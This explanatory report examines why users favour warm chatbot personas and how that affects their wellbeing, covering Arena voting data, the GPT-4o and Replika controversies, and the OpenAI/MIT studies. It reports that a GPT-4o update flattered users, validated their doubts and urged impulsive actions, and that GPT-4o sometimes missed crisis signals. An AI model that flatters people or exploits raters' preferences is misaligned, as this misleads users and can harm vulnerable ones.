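# Users' preference for warm AI personas and its effects on wellbeing

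## What a warm persona is, and how people vote on friendly answers

A chatbot has a warm persona when its manner is friendly, caring and emotionally expressive, whatever the content of its answers. Some people seek out this warmth in companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which cater to ongoing social or romantic conversation. Many users of these chatbots expect affection. Other people encounter warmth in a general assistant such as ChatGPT, perhaps while asking about a rash or a spreadsheet.

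Warmth is different from sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. A chatbot that gently explains why a business plan will lose money is warm without being sycophantic. Approving the same plan would be sycophantic even in a cold, formal tone. A relationship-seeking AI goes beyond friendliness by acting as if it were building a bond with the user, for example by claiming feelings or disclosing things about itself.

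Training on human ratings can make a model warmer, more sycophantic or both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of those signals reflect what users like. The model becomes friendlier if raters prefer a friendly answer to an equally correct curt one, and more sycophantic if they prefer answers that agree with them. Because a thumbs-up does not include a reason, the developer cannot easily tell which is happening. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pursuit of approval that exploits evaluators' quirks without really improving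 the answers.

Liking an AI's answer, relying on the AI and being better off for using it are different things, and each needs its own measurement. A vote or a thumbs-up, given moments after reading, measures liking. Reliance shows over weeks, and researchers look for emotional dependence, where people feel that they need the chatbot and become distressed without it, and for problematic use, where excessive or compulsive use harms other parts of life. Wellbeing means lasting psychological and social health. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, and a good mood just after a conversation is not enough to establish it. A person could like every answer and come back every night while growing lonelier, or could benefit from a blunt answer that nobody would upvote.

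To learn whether warmth causes any of this, researchers need an experiment that assigns people to chatbots at random. Lonely people may choose warm chatbots more often than others do, so a survey would find loneliness among those users even if the chatbots had no effect. People's moods and friendships also change over a month anyway, so researchers need a comparison group that uses a different chatbot, or none, to show how much would have changed without the warmth.

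Evidence about what users like is much easier to find because preference leaderboards publicly rank AI models by people's votes between two answers.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the best-known leaderboard in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models without naming them. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both, and only then learns which models wrote them. By October 2025 the site had recorded more than 4.2 million votes (Caoui, 2025, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*).

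Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical tool for paired contests. Each AI model receives a score, β. The log-odds that A beats B (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's) equal A's β minus B's, so two models with equal scores are equally likely to win. A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

The trouble is that a model can earn a high score by writing long, handsomely formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post from August 2024, dealt with this by adding a term to the regression:

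log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (difference in style between the two answers)

Arena estimates the weight γ from the same votes as the scores, with a separate weight for each style feature. For length, the difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their combined length, so 520 tokens (word fragments) against 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The resulting β scores compare the models as if their answers had matched in length and formatting. This is a way of controlling for a confounder, which Arena calls style control.

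It changed the rankings noticeably, moving GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up substantially. Length was the dominant style factor, well ahead of headings, bold text and lists. Length also mattered on a second leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%.

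### Do voters prefer a friendly tone?

In a 2025 post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Connor Chen and colleagues at Arena extended style control to tone. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's tone in each conversation into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They instructed it to judge only the chatbot's style, language and emotional expression, and to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was.

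Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Leaderboards usually express scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of d points on that scale means a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(0.64/0.36), or almost exactly 100 points. That is a large lead. On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, which uses the same scale for a different set of votes, about 113 points separated the top model from the twelfth.

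But the 64% is a raw win rate between answers that differed in tone and usually came from different models. If the cheerful models were also better, some of those 100 points reflect quality. Arena reran its regression with only tone and emoji count, and positive tone still had a strong effect. This check is limited because it left out length and formatting, so the regression could attribute their effects to tone if cheerful answers were also longer and used more bold text.

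Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarding a chatbot that plays along. If that is right, voters are partly rewarding a tone that fits the request, and some cheerful answers could be winning for the same reason.

The analysis measures cheerfulness better than it measures care, because of how Arena defines its labels. The "very positive" class covers extreme enthusiasm, excitement and encouragement, while the definition of neutral includes "calm". A quiet, kind reply to a bereaved person might therefore be classed as neutral.

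Caoui's independent estimate, from Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025, is much smaller. In the simplest version of the statistical model, which controls for the AI model and the answer's length, formatting and readability, a positive tone adds 0.177 to the log-odds of beating a neutral one, a 54% win rate between otherwise equal answers. When Caoui lets tastes vary between users and with the prompt, the average effect falls to 0.054, or a win rate of about 51%. In the simplest version, an answer one standard deviation longer than average gains 0.69, though Caoui notes that longer answers may also be more complete. Caoui's "positive" class is broader than Arena's "very positive", so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in labels is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 64% and 51%.

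Users vary widely in how much they prefer a positive tone. The standard deviation of this preference across users is 0.43, eight times the average. Taken at face value, this means that around 45% of users would prefer the neutral answer to a typical prompt. The preference also varies by subject, and is weak or slightly negative for coding questions.

Friendliness was also not among the five traits that best matched human votes in *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an AI annotator to judge which answer in each Arena pair showed more of a given trait, then checked how well each trait matched the votes. Structured formatting and length came top, followed by factual correctness, examples and confidence.

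Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT* that people tended to choose the less human-like answer across five preference datasets, one of them from Arena. They scored human-like tone by how much more probable GPT-2, a small language model, rated the text after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Participants in a follow-up study felt that pleasantries like "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative. Human-like is not the same as warm, but the two went together in these data, so the result fits poorly with Arena's. Taken together, the findings most plausibly mean that voters on average mildly prefer cheerful answers, prefer long and structured ones much more strongly, and differ a great deal among themselves.

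### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers could still see that a model's manner wins votes. Llama-3-70b, an earlier model from Meta, had scored close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Arena despite doing worse on standard tests. *VibeCheck* (2024) linked its appeal to humour, formatting and fewer remarks about ethics.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second-place ranking on Arena. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version dropped from second to fifth with style control switched on. Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

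Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said it was changing its policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was anonymous during testing, until enough new votes arrive after its public release.

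The episode cannot show that losing a friendly manner caused the fall from second to 32nd, because too much else changed. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions trait by trait on a scale where 1 means that the trait always identifies the Arena version. Friendliness and complimenting the user's prompt each scored 0.92, enthusiasm 0.95, bold and italic text 0.96, and length 0.97. Because these five traits rose together so closely, the comparison cannot show which of them won the votes. Style control moved the experimental version down by only three places, so length and formatting, at least as the formula measures them, probably do not explain the whole gap. Warmth, flattery and plain quality are all possible explanations for the rest.

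### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Later that month OpenAI ran into a related problem with ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback to the earlier version the next day. Many users were upset when OpenAI withdrew that earlier version in August 2025.

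OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

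Before launch, automated evaluations showed nothing alarming, and users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, where a small share of users receive it and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several of them worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

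This is better evidence than the Maverick episode that what users like can differ from what is good for them. The weakness was in what OpenAI measured rather than in the comparison, since A/B tests normally assign users at random. The company tracked clicks, preferences and patterns of use, which do not show whether validating someone's anger did them any good. However, the diagnosis is OpenAI's early assessment of several changes at once, and the company gave no figures for the tests. The case is also not evidence against warmth itself, because the complaint was that the model agreed with people when it should not have.

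### Who votes, and on what

Arena's researchers acknowledge that their sentiment analysis is observational. The site picks the two models at random but does not assign their tone, which varies along with the models' other traits. Answers with a positive tone may also be better in other ways.

The voters are also self-selected. Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, whose tastes may differ from the public's. Scale AI's voters are no more typical, since 89% have a college degree and their median age is 31.

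Most people vote after a single question and answer, as the conversations in Caoui's data average 1.31 turns. Casual conversation makes up only 4% of the English-language contests. Such data hardly include people like someone who has talked to a chatbot every night since a divorce, though a warm persona might matter most to them. Later experiments suggest that first impressions overstate lasting appeal. Voting between two anonymous answers also differs from choosing a chatbot to keep using, which another experiment asked people to do directly, with three AI styles.

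The average of users' votes often differs from what individual users like. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared it with the overall ranking. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.43 with Elo scores and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most people.

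That probably goes too far. These users asked 59 different questions on average, spread over 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per person. A ranking based on six contests per model would look erratic even if everyone had the same tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that the Elo method smooths away real disagreement, but it seems at least as likely that the Bradley-Terry method is fitting noise with so little data. Caoui's model separates lasting differences between users from chance in single votes, so it provides better evidence that tastes in tone vary, although its estimate of how much they vary is imprecise.

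Arena has kept adjusting its method. An August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* implies that the ordinary chat rankings apply style control by default. Arena now filters out duplicate prompts, votes from people who tried to make a model reveal its name, and votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from contests that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat, which gives voters more context than a single exchange. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies, and the regression now corrects for both biases. According to the 2025 post on sentiment, tone control would soon come to every category of the leaderboard. The changelog, which covers July 2025 to 26 October 2026, records no such step, so a cheerful manner probably still counts towards a model's score.

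## What happened when Replika and GPT-4o were changed or withdrawn

Leaderboard votes reflect the preferences of people comparing two anonymous answers. Users attached to a particular chatbot also show their preferences by protesting when the company changes it, as happened on a large scale with Replika in 2023 and with GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026.

### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika's maker, Luka, markets it as "The AI companion who cares". Roughly half of its users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Until February 2023, a feature called erotic roleplay let paying subscribers flirt and exchange sexual messages with it.

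*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and how users reacted. On 3 February 2023, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexually inappropriate content. Luka, the company behind Replika, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Companions that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". On Reddit and Discord, users described sexual rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion, including erotic roleplay.

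De Freitas and colleagues ran two surveys to find out how strong these attachments were. They recruited 101 users through Reddit communities and asked them to rate eight relationships, from a stranger to a close relative, on closeness, satisfaction and support. Users rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member on all three. However, they also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. Replika's rank above close friends could therefore reflect distant friendships or a strong attachment to Replika.

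In the other survey, 120 users imagined that Replika, a pet and various favourite products had each ceased to exist. Their expected mourning, on a 100-point scale, was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They did not expect to be more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app or car, so the mourning score probably reflects more than annoyance at losing a useful product. However, these scores are only predictions, and the researchers recruited the users through Replika's official channels with help from its chief executive.

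To measure how users reacted to what they lost in the February update, De Freitas and colleagues used language models to classify the sentiment of 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Before 3 February, there were 23 negative posts a day, and afterwards there were 141. The total number of posts also quadrupled, so the negative share rose much less, from about 25% to 38%. This rise was probably not seasonal, because the negative share hardly changed around the same date in 2022. Users don't react this way to every update either, as the negative share fell slightly after Replika launched a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023.

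Posts mentioning mental health concerns, which the researchers found by searching for phrases such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Some users were clearly in serious distress, but many more were writing as dissatisfied customers. The sadness was mostly about Replika itself. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing it altogether.

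It is hard to say how much of this was about warmth. Users lost a sexual feature they had paid for, their companions rebuffed them abruptly, and they did not know why or how long it would last. Free users, who had never had erotic roleplay, apparently noticed changes in their companions' personalities too, so users were probably reacting to more than the loss of sexual content.

### When an update seems to replace the companion

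De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the AI is no longer the same individual after an update. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone, such as a relative with a neurodegenerative disease, is still the same person. In these judgments, people give more weight to moral character and personality than to memory. Users could therefore see a companion that has turned cold as someone else, even if it remembers every conversation.

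To test this, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different versions of an update. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 when the companion stayed the same and 51 when it turned cold and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together. When the company also let users return to the original companion, mourning after the cold update averaged 39, so the option removed a little over a quarter of the increase. Offering the same option when nothing had changed raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

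This experiment is better evidence about coldness than the Reddit posts, because participants were randomly assigned what to imagine and the update did not single out sex. Still, they were imagining outright rejection as well as a cooler tone, and 51 is only the middle of the scale. The role of identity is also less certain than the effect of the update. People who felt the companion was no longer the same mourned more, but they answered both sets of questions on one page, and the first feeling may not have caused the second.

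Even a technical improvement can produce this reaction. In a further experiment with 302 users, some imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. Others imagined a companion so capable that it was talking with over 8,000 other people and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, as in the film *Her*. Both groups agreed that the new version was more capable. Mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 after the language upgrade and 40 when the companion also loved other people. The sense of lost identity rose from 18 to 46 with the language upgrade alone, although that upgrade did not make the companion less warm. A company can therefore upset users simply by making a chatbot different, and users who protest against an update are not always asking for warmth.

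In July 2026, at least two large platforms removed companions that Chinese users had built, on the same day that new national rules on human-like AI services took effect. The rules forbid providers to induce emotional dependence. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a report based on interviews with more than ten users, describes people copying out years of chats to rebuild their companions elsewhere. Others refused to try because they felt the companion would not be the same, even with its data and memories intact.

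### GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement

GPT-4o, a general assistant, was ChatGPT's default model until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days as the default and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Willison pointed out at the time that there was no transition period. The older models disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5.

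Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human".

OpenAI quickly restored access to GPT-4o. According to Willison, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 8 August that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using the model while the company monitored how many did. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025), said that GPT-5 would get a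 warmer personality.

In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, including GPT-4o. Wu's data show that users complained about this too.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI argued that it had since improved the personality of newer models and given users more control over tone. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April.

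The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people, though the number of daily users is lower. OpenAI also gave only 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty. It gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, both of which it retired later in 2026.

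### What the protesters wrote

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as grief for a friend or gratitude for comfort, and 13% expressed practical dependence, such as that of a creative business that had used GPT-4o as a partner. Some posts expressed both. One user felt that a companion called Rui would not be the same individual on another model, writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

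These percentages describe a campaign and cannot be applied to ChatGPT's users in general, because Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts whose owners had chosen to post under a protest hashtag. The results also depend heavily on how researchers collect and classify posts. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly from X and about 75 in each language, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in expressing loss, but with so few posts, it could also reflect which ones the search happened to find.

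Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its manner or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Among posts that made demands, calls for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions were slightly more common (46%) than calls for access to GPT-4o (42%).

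Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using one human coder on a sample of 200 posts, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The broader finding that the protest was about more than affection is better supported, because Lai reached a similar conclusion by hand.

Neither study can show why people really protested. Lai points out that users may exaggerate grief for an audience. They may also play it down. Some of the Chinese users who lost companions in 2026 insisted they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their "digital intellectual property", but the journalists who interviewed them thought they were avoiding the word "love".

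### Were the later models less empathetic?

Protesters often described GPT-4o's successors as cold or soulless. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether the successors had lost empathy. They put GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as bereavement, panic attacks and a lonely retiree's growing reliance on AI. They ran each script five times per model, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

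Empathy scores averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be chance. But crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while advice safety, which includes leaving clinical questions to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 early on, whereas GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman consider this the most critical result for safety.

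Keeman and Keeman's results do not show that users imagined the coldness. The study instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference in default manner that users were complaining about. It also tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's developer interface, while most protesters in August 2025 were reacting to GPT-5 inside ChatGPT. The judge that scored empathy is a product of the first author's company, and no human raters checked its scores. Its empathy score rewards recognising and validating feelings, which a chatbot can do in a fairly flat tone. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and changed later models in response.

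The crisis scores depend on the same unchecked judge, but they raise a problem with treating users' loyalty as a sign of quality. Keeman and Keeman observe that a person in crisis cannot evaluate whether the chatbot has noticed the crisis. A user could therefore love a model that had missed the warning signs.

### The case for user choice

The protesters' central argument was that people should choose which model they talk to. Lai quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Others stressed that they had paid for a choice of models. Lai found that about half of the posts using words such as "forced" or "imposed" (16 of 31) also appealed to rights or consent, compared with about 15% of other posts. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that people were angry about losing the choice as well as the model. Platformer argued that AI companies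 should give at least several months' notice and let users control more of what they get, except where a model risks catastrophic harm.

OpenAI now makes a version of the same argument about tone. It wants to give people more control over how ChatGPT "feels to use", and it cites the principle of "treating adults like adults" in its plans for adult users. In August 2025, Altman was already confident that OpenAI could offer "way more customisation than we do now while still encouraging healthy use", according to Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025). OpenAI was trying to weaken users' attachment as well as satisfy it, and had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among GPT-5's improvements.

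The argument for choice is strongest when it concerns how companies make changes. People who have built their work or their evenings around a chatbot need time to adjust, whether or not it was good for them, and the distress of losing it suddenly is itself a harm. But their grief does not show that the relationship was good for them. People also grieve for partners who treated them badly, and distress at separation is part of what emotional dependence means. Some users may have been right that GPT-4o helped them through depression, and companion chatbots have eased loneliness in some experiments. The studies of Replika and #keep4o cannot settle whether the chatbots benefited users, because they did not measure users' wellbeing before the change or compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

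Users who mainly miss the tone can now adjust it. ChatGPT offers a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025, users have also been able to set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji use, and headers and lists to more, less or the default. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a request for job interview tips gets "You've got this" with extra warmth, and a plain list of preparations with less. According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, the choice of style does not affect what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. In one of its examples, someone asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Friendly reply begins "Probably", then adds that this is "not a moral failing", which is warm without being sycophantic. OpenAI chose these examples, though, and its help pages give no evidence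 on whether a warmer setting makes ChatGPT agree with people more readily.

A warmth setting also cannot replace GPT-4o for users who believe that the model itself was their companion. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still running in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to shut down the oldest version of the model available to developers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that people could run it without the company. That would protect users from losing the model again, but OpenAI could no longer correct it if it failed to recognize a user's crisis or fostered dependence.

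## The 2025 OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies of emotional ChatGPT use

In March 2025, before the disputes over GPT-4o, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies that give more direct evidence than the protests of how many people use ChatGPT emotionally and how those people fare. One analysed how people were already using ChatGPT. The other was a month-long randomised trial that measured participants' loneliness and gave some of them a more engaging chatbot than the rest.

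### How common emotional use was

Affective use of a chatbot means using it for emotional support, companionship or other emotionally engaged conversation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for affective use in more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about some text from a conversation with yes, no or unsure. One question is whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie".

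Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence, problematic use and self-esteem issues. Twenty narrower ones then look for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot asking personal questions. A narrow classifier runs only if a broad one linked to it returns a yes, and otherwise the software records a no. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, so the results are more reliable for broad patterns than for any single conversation.

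The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to encourage affective use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and they triggered a few classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

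Even among power users, most people rarely had emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 power users who mainly used English. For most classifiers, the typical user triggered the classifier in less than 1% of conversations. The top tenth of users did so regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users who most often sought support were not necessarily those whom ChatGPT most often called by pet names such as "honey".

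Affective use is probably even rarer across ChatGPT as a whole. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice chats triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text chats. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. But ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so even a small fraction is a lot of people.

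Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, though the view was slightly more common among power users. Nine months before GPT-4o's withdrawal, power users also reported slightly more distress when ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered more of the classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers have some validity. The results cover only people who chose to answer the survey.

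The researchers followed power users for up to three months. Most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. The researchers could not tell from the records whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the increase, and the records included no measure of wellbeing.

### The month-long trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text only, a neutral voice that was professional and emotionally distant, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also randomly assigned one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received practical ones,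 such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

The trial had four outcomes, each an average of a participant's answers to a questionnaire. The last column of the table gives the regression coefficient for daily time spent with ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Scale | A higher score means | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
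| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling lonelier | 0.03 |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Needing the chatbot more | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | More excessive or compulsive use | 0.04 |

On average, participants finished the month less lonely, but they also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to finish worse off on all four measures than those who used it less.

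If the coefficients are scale points per extra minute of daily use, a participant who talked to ChatGPT for ten more minutes a day than another would finish about 0.3 points lonelier on the four-point scale. That is a noticeable difference, but few participants differed that much in their use, because most did little more than the required five minutes. Across all participants, the correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation. The coefficients for dependence and problematic use may miss some early effects, since participants first answered those questionnaires after a week of use.

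### Did the engaging voice do any harm?

The trial tested a warm persona by comparing an engaging ChatGPT voice with a neutral one that differed only in its personality instructions. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. The heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group that had the engaging voice and could choose their own topics.

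The engaging voice did not produce worse outcomes than the neutral voice, although it should have if longer use makes people lonelier. The neutral voice looked worse in one respect, because its heavier users socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. People who began with high emotional dependence also improved more with the engaging voice than with text, though those two conditions differed in both personality and medium.

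This is mildly reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a small harm. The engaging voice added only 0.6 minutes of use a day. Even if the whole association between time and loneliness were causal, that would raise loneliness by about 0.02 points, far too little to detect with around 330 people per voice. Any larger harm would have had to come from the personality rather than the extra time.

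The difference in personality may also have been too slight. Classifiers detected more emotional cues in the engaging voice than in the neutral one, but participants did not clearly respond with more emotion. ChatGPT's text replies showed more of these cues than either voice, so the text groups were not using a cold chatbot. A voice can also be engaging because it is lively or funny, without being especially caring.

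### Why the heavy users may have been lonelier

Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The trial does not establish this, because the researchers randomised the voice and the subject but let people decide how long to talk. Loneliness could lead people to talk for longer, which would produce the same correlation between loneliness and use. There was some sign of this, as people who socialised less at the start of the month went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

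The researchers controlled for participants' starting scores when they related time spent using ChatGPT to the final outcomes. This accounts for loneliness that existed before the trial, but not for events during it. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT every evening.

The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the average fall in loneliness, because every group used it. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week randomised study of 296 first-year university students that included a comparison group without AI. Texting with a stranger reduced loneliness, but a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than keeping a journal did. The chatbot appeared to ease negative mood, and the researchers stress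 that they found no evidence of harm. They suspect that students benefited from being able to support the stranger in return. If so, even a very kind chatbot could lack what helped them.

The trial's main analysis adjusted for time spent, so it compared people in different groups who had used ChatGPT for equally long. This is a problem because people used the engaging voice for longer. If that voice made them lonelier by keeping them talking, comparing only people who talked for the same time would hide the harm.

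The adjustment can also create a difference where none exists. For example, the neutral voice might be so dull that only very lonely people use it for fifteen minutes a day, while the engaging voice keeps all sorts of people talking that long. Among the fifteen-minute users, those with the engaging voice would then be less lonely on average, even if neither voice had affected anyone. Both biases would make the engaging voice look better than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to one voice with everyone assigned to the other, regardless of usage, would avoid them.

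After adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, people in both voice groups were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people in the text groups. However, voice users talked for longer, so the adjustment may account for some of their advantage.

### Loneliness and companionship over a year

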